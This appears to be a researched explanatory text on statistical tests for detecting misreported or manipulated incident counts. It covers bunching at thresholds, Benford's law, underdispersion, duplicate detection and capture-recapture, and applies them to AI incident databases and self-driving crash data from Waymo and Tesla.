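A rule that applies above some number gives people a reason to stay just under it. US equal employment law covers firms with 15 or more workers, for example, so an owner who wants to avoid it may stop hiring at 14. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for this. It needs the exact value for every case on both sides of the threshold, and it has two steps:

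1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bars, making sure that no bar straddles the threshold.
2. Smooth the bars to the left and right of the threshold separately, giving most weight to the nearest ones, and read off the height of each curve where it meets the threshold.

The test statistic is the log of the right-hand height minus the log of the left-hand height. It should be close to zero if nobody is adjusting the values. McCrary tried it on US elections to the House of Representatives, where nobody can easily fix a vote share at just over 50%, and found no break. He did find a clear break in votes on bills inside the House, where members can see how others vote and trade favours.

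Suppose a rule requires companies to report crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, and repair records show 60 crashes costing just under that and 40 costing just over. The statistic is about ln(40/60), or −0.41. With so few crashes, its standard error is roughly 0.20, so the gap is barely significant. If there had been 50 crashes on each side and companies had moved only 5 from above the limit to below it, the counts would be 55 and 45. The statistic would be about −0.20, and the test would probably fail to detect the misreporting.

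Failing to detect a jump at the threshold is weak evidence of honesty. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 tests for such jumps with data from 36 published studies. In more than 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50% jump.

The test also assumes that everyone who manipulates the figures does so in the same direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark some borderline pupils down so that they get extra lessons, and mark an equal number up so that they avoid the lessons. The number of pupils on each side of the cutoff stays the same, so the test finds nothing. The effects could cancel out in the same way if AI companies lowered damage estimates to avoid reports and claimants raised them to force reports.

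Rounding is the most common innocent explanation for a break. People who estimate a repair cost tend to write round figures such as $1,000, and if the rule requires a report only above $1,000, those estimates need no report. The user can check whether the same clump appears at $2,000 or $3,000, where no rule applies, and whether the clump at $1,000 existed before the rule took effect.

The main obstacle with AI data is that official files usually include only cases on one side of the threshold. NHTSA's current crash order exempts some crashes of automated vehicles that cause no more than $1,000 of damage, and the test needs those crashes. Insurers or repair shops might have records of them.

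Incident counts that depend on a score have the same problem. In the study of AI scheming on X, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the pass mark. High scores were rare throughout the study, so 5 would be the most common passing score even without bunching. Only a comparison with the number of posts that scored 4 could show whether the model had raised doubtful posts to a 5.

### First digits

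In many sets of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, 12.5% for 3 and 4.6% for 9. Growth helps explain this pattern. A quantity growing at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with a first digit of 1. People who make up figures tend to use the digits more evenly.

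The user counts the first digits, compares their shares with those expected under Benford's law, and uses a chi-squared test to see whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected cases per digit. Only 4.6% of figures should begin with 9, so the user needs about 110 figures to meet it.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, applied Benford's law to the Toxics Release Inventory, in which US plants report their own emissions. They expected the plants' reports to fit the law only where the first digits of air concentrations measured by government monitors became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit. They concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals.

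An inaccurate estimate is not necessarily dishonest, since a plant may round its figures or reuse last year's. Accuracy can also change over time. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used a change in regulation to study lead reports again with the same law, and they call the improvement a puzzle in their subtitle.

*Validity and Self-Reported Data* recommends Benford's law more widely, for self-reported figures such as prison populations and fish landings, but the law's record with Covid figures is a reason for caution. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) tested 185 countries and found some evidence of manipulation in about a third of them, mostly in the figures for deaths, though it acknowledges that this interpretation assumes that a departure from the law indicates manipulation. *Reliability of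 COVID-19 data and government policies* (2022) describes one study of the early pandemic in which countries' cumulative totals fitted the law reasonably well, and another, over two years, in which the fit varied greatly between countries. An epidemic that grows steadily should fit because its counts pass through many sizes, but one that levels off at 3,000 cases a day will produce many counts that begin with 3, even if the government reports them honestly.

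Benford's law is the wrong test for numbers that stay within a narrow range. If a hotline receives between 30 and 49 reports every week, every count begins with 3 or 4, and the test will flag the data every time. The test also fails for assigned numbers, such as case numbers, and for figures with a reporting threshold. If companies have to report only losses above $5,000, losses of $1,000 to $4,999 are missing, and the first digits 1 to 4 become rarer than the law predicts.

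Even where Benford's law applies, testing against it misses the simplest ways to cheat. A company that halved every figure would still pass, because multiplying numbers that follow the law by a constant leaves the pattern intact. A company that dropped a random half of its reports would also pass. The test can catch people who invent individual figures, but it is a poor test for suppression.

### Counts that are too steady

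The number of independent events varies by chance from week to week. If each person in a large population has the same small chance of an accident every day, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. A series that averages 40 accidents a week should therefore have a variance of about 40, and most weeks should fall between about 27 and 53.

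Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because one cause can produce several events and the underlying risk changes. Unusually low variation is much harder to explain. *Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) looked for it in Covid figures. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths, with a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6. Kobak simulated random figures with the same mean a million times, and only 7 of the simulations varied less than Russia's figures. The US figures for that week had a variance of more than 130,000.

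A user can do a similar test by hand on a series of weekly counts. The statistic is the number of weeks minus one, multiplied by the variance and divided by the mean. If 20 weekly counts have a mean of 40 and a variance of 6, the statistic is 19 × 6 ÷ 40, or 2.85. For independent events it should be around 19, the number of degrees of freedom, and would fall below about 10 only 5% of the time. Independent events would produce a value as low as 2.85 only about 7 times in a million, so some person or process is evening out these counts.

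Kobak then screened 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks, for both cases and deaths. That is 47,400 tests, and a 5% false alarm rate could flag more than 2,000 weeks by chance, so he singled out a country only if it failed in at least 15 weeks or in four consecutive weeks. Seventeen countries met that threshold on deaths and three more on cases. When he ran the test on regions, 82 of Russia's 85 failed, compared with none of 60 US jurisdictions. When he tested weekly totals, Nicaragua stood out because it had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021.

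Kobak considers deliberate tampering the most likely explanation, partly because many of the flagged countries also had large numbers of excess deaths that they did not attribute to Covid. He adds that the tampering need not be malicious, since an official might spread a backlog evenly over several days. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (Roukema, 2021) used a different method and also found unusually smooth figures in several countries. In some, the counts hovered near a round number, such as 10,000 a day in India and 1,000 in Belarus. Countries with less press freedom also tended to have smoother figures. Roukema does not rule out that the round numbers are coincidences.

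Limited capacity is the main innocent explanation. A country that can run only 5,000 tests a day may report close to that many cases every day. Kobak thinks this is unlikely for the countries he studied, because most of the flags concerned deaths, and many came in weeks when a country was reporting fewer than it had before. Limited capacity is a much more plausible explanation for AI incidents. If a few volunteers have time to add 40 entries a week to a database, the number added will be steady however many incidents occur. Users should count incidents by the date they happened, not the date someone entered them.

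The test can detect someone who works towards a target or holds back reports from a busy week to release in a quiet one, but not someone who leaves out a fixed share. If a company hides a random half of its crashes, the rest still vary as independent events do, around a lower mean. Inflation can even make the series look more irregular than it should, because entering every event twice doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Kobak stresses that a country the test does not flag may still have inaccurate figures.

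### Near-identical texts

Someone who wants to raise a count with little effort may file the same story many times. To check for this, a user needs the text of each report. One common method is to break every text into overlapping runs of five words and calculate the share of runs that each pair of texts has in common. Two people who describe the same event in their own words will have few runs in common. The user sorts the pairs by similarity, reads the most similar ones and checks who sent them and when.

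Comparing every text with every other in a list of 1,000 reports produces 499,500 pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in 10,000 looks suspiciously alike, the user will have about 50 false matches to read.

When the text is not public, a user can compare other fields. Qi and colleagues first removed 4.1 million rows that FAERS held as earlier versions of the same case. But if a patient, a doctor and a lawyer each report the same injury, FAERS may give it three case numbers, and that step leaves all three in. For records showing when a problem began, the researchers looked for reports on the same drug with the same treatment date, event date, sex and country. They treated matches as one case and removed 1,215 of 12,392 records, or almost 10%. They call a match evidence of duplication, not proof. Different patients can share all of those details, and the check can miss duplicate reports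 whose dates differ by a day.

Identical texts often have ordinary explanations. Newspapers reprint agency stories word for word, so a database needs to group articles by incident. Companies use templates, and so do campaign groups that help victims write complaints. Fifty complaints built on one template may come from fifty real victims, and an analyst can check by contacting some of the complainants. Tesla's crash reports would fail a test for duplicate text because nearly all of them have the same redaction notice in place of a narrative.

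Text matching is also becoming easier to defeat. A person who once had to copy and paste a complaint can now ask a language model for 200 versions in different words. A low similarity score therefore no longer shows that different people wrote the reports, though other details may still match or vary too regularly.

### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a regulator runs one of these tests on 1,000 firms, of which 20 are cheating. The test has 60% power, meaning it flags 60% of the cheating firms, and it wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

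| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest firms | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 flagged firms, about 20%, are cheating. A journalist who published all 61 names would wrongly accuse 49 firms and still miss 8 of the 20 cheats. A 5% false alarm rate does not make 95% of the flags correct, because that share also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows beforehand. If 200 of the firms were cheating, the test would flag 120 cheats and 40 honest firms, so 75% of the flags would be correct.

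The test still helps the regulator decide where to look, because it now has to inspect about five flagged firms to find one cheat, instead of 50 random ones. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 7 cheats and 2 or 3 honest firms flagged, if it were independent of the first. Tests on a single dataset often aren't independent. One faulty computer system can delay a firm's reports, release them in a batch and fill in the same text for each, so three flags may have one innocent cause.

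### Which tests suit AI data

The tests that compare reporters, dates and texts work best on current AI data, while those that need many precise amounts mostly don't work.

| Test | Where a user can try it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter split | AI Incident Database; CyberTipline; NHTSA crash reports | Records rarely show whether a reporter has a stake in the total |
| Delay and batches | NHTSA crash reports; AI Incident Database | The public cannot always see when a company learned of an event |
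| Near-identical texts | AI Incident Database; crash narratives | Reprinted news stories; redactions |
| Too little variation | Weekly or monthly totals for a whole database | Uncertain dates; too few incidents per company |
| First digits | Amounts lost to AI-enabled fraud | Most incidents have no amount attached |
| Bunching | Internal company or insurance records | Public files leave out events below the threshold |

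The reporter split is the best place to start. In its simplest form, it only requires counting the reports from each source and checking whether one source dominates. That was enough to raise doubts about the CyberTipline's half-year total, most of which came from Amazon. A user can do the same with submitters and publications in the AI Incident Database, and with the field in NHTSA's data that records how the company learned of each crash.

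Small numbers limit the other tests. The AI Incident Database recorded about seven incidents a week in 2025, which is enough to test the whole series for unnatural steadiness. But the 21 listed companies in Chincholikar and Chawla's study averaged only about two incidents a year each, too few for tests of delay, variation or digits to reveal much about any one company.

Odds ratios have the same limit. With only two reports of a harm for a product, the confidence interval stretches at least fourfold in each direction, so the ratio has to exceed 4 to be distinguishable from 1. With 100 reports, a ratio of about 1.2 can be enough if the other cells are large. After cleaning, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025. If these were split among several chatbots, and then by who reported them, most cells would hold one case or none.

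## Comparing separate sources

A company that leaves a random half of its crashes off a list can pass every test that uses only that list. A second list, made by somebody else, can reveal the gap. Using it requires deciding which entries on the two lists describe the same event, and matching errors affect every later calculation.

### Deciding that two entries are one event

Allmendinger and colleagues faced this problem when they merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, using copies from early September 2026. They worked in five steps:

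1. They joined records that cited the same article or carried the same AI Incident Database number.
2. A language model read the monitor's other events and dropped those that reported no actual harm or gave AI no part in causing it.
3. Software grouped records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries had enough distinctive words in common.
4. The model divided each group into incidents. It joined a lawsuit to the event it concerned, but kept similar accidents apart.
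5. Where human editors had listed two events separately, the researchers merged them only if the model judged them the same in at least two of three runs. The later runs did not see the first answer.

This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two human-edited databases supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the monitor. Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor a few months earlier, so about a third of its entries dropped out, presumably because they were duplicates or involved no actual harm.

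Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge "erases an incident". This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it raises the total. They compared the model's labels with a human coder's, but none of their five robustness checks tests the merging. The 45-day window probably leaves some duplicates too. If the monitor lists a lawsuit as a new event a year after the harm and cites different articles, the software may never compare the two records. A user could measure the problem by drawing 100 of the 6,129 entries at random and searching for each one in the human-edited databases.

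### Matching redacted reports to the news

Journalists have matched records by hand to get around Tesla's redactions. Tesla's crash reports still show the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert, who edits the car news site Electrek, converts the time to the local time zone and compares it with the time police gave for a fatal crash in the news. He then confirms that the city, vehicle and death match, and checks that no other crash that month fits.

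By October 15, 2026, Lambert had matched nine fatal crashes. The press had covered all nine as ordinary accidents, without mentioning driver assistance. In Clute, Texas, police had suggested that a driver who left the road might have had a medical episode. Tesla's report showed the driver-assistance system engaged at 104 mph, a speed that Lambert found nowhere in the public record.

The time of day narrows the search but cannot confirm a match, because Tesla's reports give the month of a crash but not the date. If a large city has 20 fatal crashes a month, spread evenly over the day, one or two would fall within an hour of the reported time by chance. An unrelated crash is much less likely to also involve the same model of car, so the vehicle matters a great deal. The match in Moraine, Ohio, is somewhat weaker because no outlet had identified the car as a Tesla, so it rests on the other details.

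A correct match shows that the system was on shortly before a particular death, but not that it caused the death. Lambert also infers from some manoeuvres, such as a left turn at an intersection, that the drivers were using Full Self-Driving and not the older Autopilot. That is plausible, but the software version, which would confirm it, is redacted.

A user can't find a crash that Tesla left out by starting from Tesla's reports. The user has to start from news stories and look for each crash in the federal data. Lambert did this with a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, where a Tesla crossed a median and killed another driver. The crash was missing from the federal data at first but appeared in the next release, as it would after an ordinary delay. If it had never appeared, Tesla might have left it out, or the car's driving system might have been switched off. News stories rarely contain enough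 information to tell which.

### Two tallies of Tesla deaths

TeslaDeaths.com, a website that tallies deaths in Tesla crashes from sources such as local news, has consistently listed more deaths involving driver assistance than the regulator has. *NHTSA ADAS SGO and TeslaDeaths.com Compared*, a post on flyingpenguin by a blogger hostile to Tesla, compares 41 deaths on the website with 17 in the regulator's data. Kothari (2023), in *Dark Side Of Tesla Autopilot*, also gives the official figure as 17 deaths, along with 736 crashes. A later flyingpenguin post, *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths*, reports 44 deaths on the website and 29 in the regulator's data.

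Tesla supplies most of the official data and benefits from a low count, while its critics benefit from a high one. A death on both lists is well supported because two parties with opposite interests agree on it. Deaths on only one list are disputed.

flyingpenguin treats the gap as a cover-up. The blog reports that NHTSA found gaps in Tesla's vehicle data and that Tesla collects data on around 18% of crashes reported to police. It concludes that the company allegedly hides over 80% of crashes by design. That doesn't follow, because a car that fails to transmit data has not hidden anything on purpose. The 18% also covers crashes of every severity, and Tesla is more likely to hear about one that kills somebody.

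The lists may also cover different things. Walter Huang's Autopilot death in 2018, for example, came three years before NHTSA's order. A news-based tally can include deaths abroad, or deaths where relatives suspect that Autopilot was on. Anyone comparing the totals would first have to restrict both lists to the same country, period and definition.

Between the two posts, the official count rose by 12 and the campaigners' by 3. NHTSA may have been catching up with deaths already listed on the website, or adding deaths missing from it. Lambert's nine matches show that the campaigners' method also misses cases, since none of those crashes would have been linked to driver assistance from press reports. The true total could therefore exceed both counts. Matching the deaths one by one would show how many are on both lists and how many are on only one.

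### Estimating what both lists missed

Researchers can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events neither one recorded. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see what share has marks.

Suppose List A has 200 incidents, List B has 150, and 30 are on both. List A therefore caught 30 of List B's 150, or 20%. If List A catches the same share of all incidents, its 200 entries are 20% of the total, and the total is 1,000. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number they share:

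*N* = *ab*/*m* = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

| | On List B | Not on List B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On List A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on List A | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, and the method estimates that another 680 are on neither, for a total of 1,000. The standard error of that total is the square root of *ab*(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*)/*m*³, or about 151, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,300 from chance alone.

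That interval assumes that the lists contain no false entries, that the user matched entries across them perfectly, and that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. These assumptions often fail for AI incident lists.

| What is wrong | Estimate from the lists | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 entries on List A are false | 1,000 | 750 |
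| 50 entries on each list are false | 1,000 | 500 |
| The lists follow the same news and share 60 entries | 500 | 1,000 |
| The user misses 6 of the 30 matches | 1,250 | 1,000 |

An invented event on one list will rarely appear on the other, so it inflates the estimate by lengthening the list without adding to the overlap. If 50 of List A's entries are false, the correct estimate is (150 × 150) ÷ 30, or 750, rather than 1,000. Somebody who pads one list therefore raises the estimate of hidden harm as well as the count. False entries that appear on both lists lower the estimate. If 10 of the 30 shared entries are false, the correct figure is (190 × 140) ÷ 20, or 1,330.

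A cautious matching rule affects a capture-recapture estimate much more than a simple count. If the user misses 6 of the 30 matches, the number of different incidents rises only from 320 to 326, but the capture-recapture estimate rises by a quarter. Allmendinger and colleagues' rule of keeping doubtful records apart suits their catalogue, but it would raise a capture-recapture estimate.

Shared sources push the estimate down. If List A and List B both rely on the same newspapers, they will tend to catch the same incidents and miss the same ones. With 60 shared entries, the estimate is (200 × 150) ÷ 60, or 500. If List B copied all its entries from List A, the estimate would be 200, the length of List A. The three AI incident databases have this problem because they all draw heavily on the press. Allmendinger and colleagues could join records by article and by the AI Incident Database's own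 numbers, which suggests that the databases also draw on one another.

Two independent lists can still give a low estimate if some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose 200 incidents are conspicuous, and List A includes 60% of them and List B 50%. Another 800 happen in private, and each list includes 5% of those. List A then has 160 entries, List B has 140, and they share about 62, which gives an estimate of 361 instead of the true 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately would fix this in principle, but the lists would share only two private incidents, and one more match would cut the estimate for that group from 800 to 533.

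Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. For example, a victim who settles in confidence may never speak to a reporter, so settled cases would be unusually rare in the news. Tesla deaths have the opposite problem. Under NHTSA's order, a news report can give the company notice of a crash, so crashes covered in the press are more likely to reach the regulator too. A capture-recapture estimate from the two tallies would therefore probably be too low, though false entries on the campaigners' list would push it up.

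### The trafficking dispute

With three or more lists, statisticians use multiple systems estimation, an extension of capture-recapture. They count how many events appear on each combination of lists and fit a model that can allow for links between the lists. Three lists give seven observable combinations. Estimating the eighth group, the events on no list, requires an assumption that the data cannot test.

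In 2014 the UK Home Office used this method to estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) challenged this estimate in *On the unreliability of multiple systems estimation*. The modellers had assumed that some links between the lists did not exist, and had included the others only where they were statistically significant. Using simulated data with known properties, Whitehead and colleagues found that the method substantially overstated its reliability even when the links assumed to be absent really were absent. They called the procedure "totally unsound" when those links were present.

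Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Kevin Bales had helped to produce the work behind the original range, so he had a stake in the figure and was also well placed to explain it. The method remained in use after the dispute, and Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a review for the country's Anti-Slavery Commissioner, assesses it as one option alongside surveys and other approaches.

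Researchers are also extending the method to events of different sizes. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the number of unrecorded fatal incidents and the number of deaths in them. Estimates of AI harm also need to treat incidents and victims separately, because one missing entry may represent a single victim or thousands. If large incidents are more likely to make the news, multiplying the number of missing incidents by the average size of the recorded ones would overstate the harm.

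Two or three news-based databases could produce an estimate of hidden AI incidents with a range as narrow as the one from 10,000 to 13,000. That range would be falsely precise, because it would leave out almost all the uncertainty.

### Why raw crash counts mislead

Police, insurance and court records can serve as benchmarks because the company under study does not compile them. But a comparison misleads if the share of incidents they record differs from the share the company records. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example.

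Until June 2025, NHTSA's order required self-driving companies to report any physical contact, however slight. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes. The same paper cites an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), whereas a company that breaks the order puts its business at risk.

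Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, but they judged that only 64 were serious enough that a person would normally have reported them. Those 64 crashes give Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting all 372 would raise Waymo's rate to 7.4 and make it look 83% higher than the human rate.

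They reached this figure by cleaning the federal data. Accounting for duplicate and updated filings reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736. The three researchers read the written account of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 (22%).

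This judgement is subjective, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of its 372 crashes were reportable. That would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 they considered too minor.

The filings allow a partial check because some of them mention police involvement. Police involvement was noted for 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Applying these shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, not 64. Waymo's rate would then be 59% below the human rate, a smaller but still large gap.

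### Ways to equalise the recording rates

Researchers have several ways to make the two sides comparable, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Drop company reports that a driver would not have made to the police | Researchers have to judge from accounts that the companies wrote |
| Add an estimate of unreported human crashes | Assumes that these resemble the companies' minor contacts |
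| Compare only severe crashes, such as those that set off air bags | Leaves few crashes to compare |
| Use insurance claims for both sides | Few researchers can get the data, and they cover limited places and periods |

Human recording rates also differ between cities. Teoh and colleagues' results by city, in crashes per million miles, look inconsistent until the injury crashes are separated out:

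| | Waymo, all | Human, all | Difference | Waymo, injury | Human, injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |

Waymo seems to do much worse in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but most of the gap disappears when only injury crashes are compared. Human drivers in the two cities have injury crashes at nearly the same rate, but 53% of police-reported human crashes in San Francisco involve an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes, which makes the city's human drivers look safer than they are. Streetsblog's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent reporting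 may explain the city's result. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which would widen the difference in recorded minor crashes. Austin's figures cover too few crashes to support a firm conclusion.

Counts of injury crashes depend less on reporting habits, but they favour Waymo in another way. In 31 of its 64 reportable crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between self-driving and human crashes. Having fewer injuries is still a benefit, but not all of the reduction comes from better driving.

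### Companies' own accounts of their crashes

Jang used a different method that needs no mileage data, so he could include every self-driving operator that files with NHTSA. He reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents, then compared the mix of crash types in the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police reports. Single-vehicle crashes' share of self-driving crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human-driven crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. These results do not show whether self-driving cars crash more or less often overall.

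Jang also found that fields that seem objective can be misleading. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 incidents, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up about ten times as large a share of the total as they do among human drivers. None of those reversing crashes remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

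The written accounts are even weaker evidence because the companies write them. A language model read each account and judged whether the crash was serious enough to report to the police. It answered no for 240 of the 512 crashes in which another field named a police agency, and 237 of those 240 accounts never mentioned the police. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the company's account in only 7.

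Teoh and colleagues also relied on these accounts, so they may have missed some reportable crashes and some in which the Waymo car hit the other vehicle. They found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure comes from only two crashes. Jang instead used the points of contact to determine which vehicle struck the other. In serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. The self-driving cars' advantage therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the accounts, though the wording may exaggerate it.

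News databases provide a worse numerator for incident rates than company filings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents by the 23.4 million miles that companies drove autonomously in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. That is not far from a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper warns against the comparison because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies, while the miles come only from California. The rate also includes only about 39 incidents, although companies reported hundreds of crashes to NHTSA over roughly the same years. The missing crashes partly offset the extra incidents, which is why the rate looks similar to the human one.

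### Who paid for the comparisons

All the main comparisons favour Waymo, but Waymo supplied at least part of the data for each, and its employees wrote some of them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the insurance comparison, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. IIHS, which insurers fund, published Teoh and colleagues' study.

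| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own study | 7.1 million, to October 2023 | 55% fewer police-reported crashes; 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | 50 million, to December 2024 | 68% fewer reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |

IIHS's finding that Waymo does better than human drivers is the most persuasive of the three because IIHS has no stake in Waymo's success. But Waymo filed the crash reports that IIHS counted, and the mileage came from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Only the data on human drivers came from outside the company. The results are also becoming dated. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, more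 than five times the distance IIHS studied.

Insurance claims provide a better check on whether Waymo reports its crashes, because the people it hits file them. Even compared with newer human-driven cars that have recent safety technology, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Claims also miss some crashes, since people settle small bumps privately, and a crash that was clearly the other driver's fault may never lead to a claim against Waymo.

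Tesla compares its supervised Full Self-Driving system with Teslas that people drive manually, and calls this the most direct and statistically valid comparison. One advantage is that the same vehicle sensors record crashes in both groups. But drivers choose when to switch the system on and can take over when a situation looks dangerous, so the two groups' miles may not be equally difficult to drive. Tesla also compares the system with a national average that it derives from government data, which reintroduces the difference in recording rates.

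To test whether a self-driving company omits crashes, a researcher could start from police reports that name its cars and look for each crash in the company's filings to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues reasoned similarly about deaths, assuming that Waymo and its rivals had not left out any fatal crash, because the media would have covered it. This assumption is reasonable for deaths but gives no assurance about minor injuries.

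Chatbot conversations that go wrong leave no police report, so court records are often the nearest equivalent. A complaint may quote the conversation at length, and a court can order the company to produce its logs. A researcher can check whether each case appears in an incident database or the company's disclosures and count those that are missing. Few victims sue, and the press covers many of the lawsuits, so court records can prove that a list is incomplete but not how many cases it misses.

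## Estimating a range and deciding what it can support

Court records can prove a list is incomplete, but estimating how many incidents happened takes more information. In the identity *R* = *sN* + *F*, a published count gives only *R*, the number of entries. A count of 300 is consistent with 300 real incidents, perfect recording and no false entries. If 90 entries are false, it is also consistent with 1,050 real incidents of which 20% were recorded, or 3,000 of which 7% were recorded.

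Analyzing the 300 entries alone cannot show which of these totals is right, but adding two small samples can. Auditing a random sample of entries gives an estimate of how many are false, and checking the list for events known from another source gives an estimate of what share of real events it includes.

### A worked estimate

Suppose two reviewers draw 100 of the 300 entries at random, check each against the list's own definition and judge 30 to be false. If the other 200 entries are similar, about 210 of the 300 are real. The reviewers have to search the whole list for duplicates, because a random 100 will rarely contain both entries for the same event. If an event has two entries, each counts as half an incident.

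The reviewers then take 50 events that they know happened, from a source such as insurance claims, and look for each one on the list. They find 10, so *s* is 10/50, or 0.20. With *f* for the false share, the estimate is:

*N* = *R*(1 − *f*)/*s* = 300 × 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 1,050

The 95% interval for 10 out of 50 runs from 11.2% to 33% by Wilson's method, which suits samples this small. Dividing 210 by each end gives a range for *N* of roughly 640 to 1,870.

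Sampling error in the audit matters much less. The audit's interval for the false share is about 22% to 40%, which moves *N* only between about 905 and 1,170 if *s* stays at 0.20. About 95% of the combined uncertainty comes from having only 50 known events, so the reviewers should use any extra time to check more of them. Auditing all 300 entries would barely narrow the range, but finding 40 matches among 200 known events would narrow it to about 805 to 1,395.

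The table shows the estimate of *N* for other false shares, at the middle and both ends of the interval for *s*.

| False share of entries | List caught 33% | List caught 20% | List caught 11.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| 30% | 640 | 1,050 | 1,870 |
| 50% | 450 | 750 | 1,340 |
| 70% | 270 | 450 | 800 |

In one cell of the table, where 30% of entries are real and the recording rate is 33%, the estimate is below the published count of 300. A count overstates the total whenever the real share of its entries is smaller than the recording rate. In every other cell the count is too low, even where most of its entries are false.

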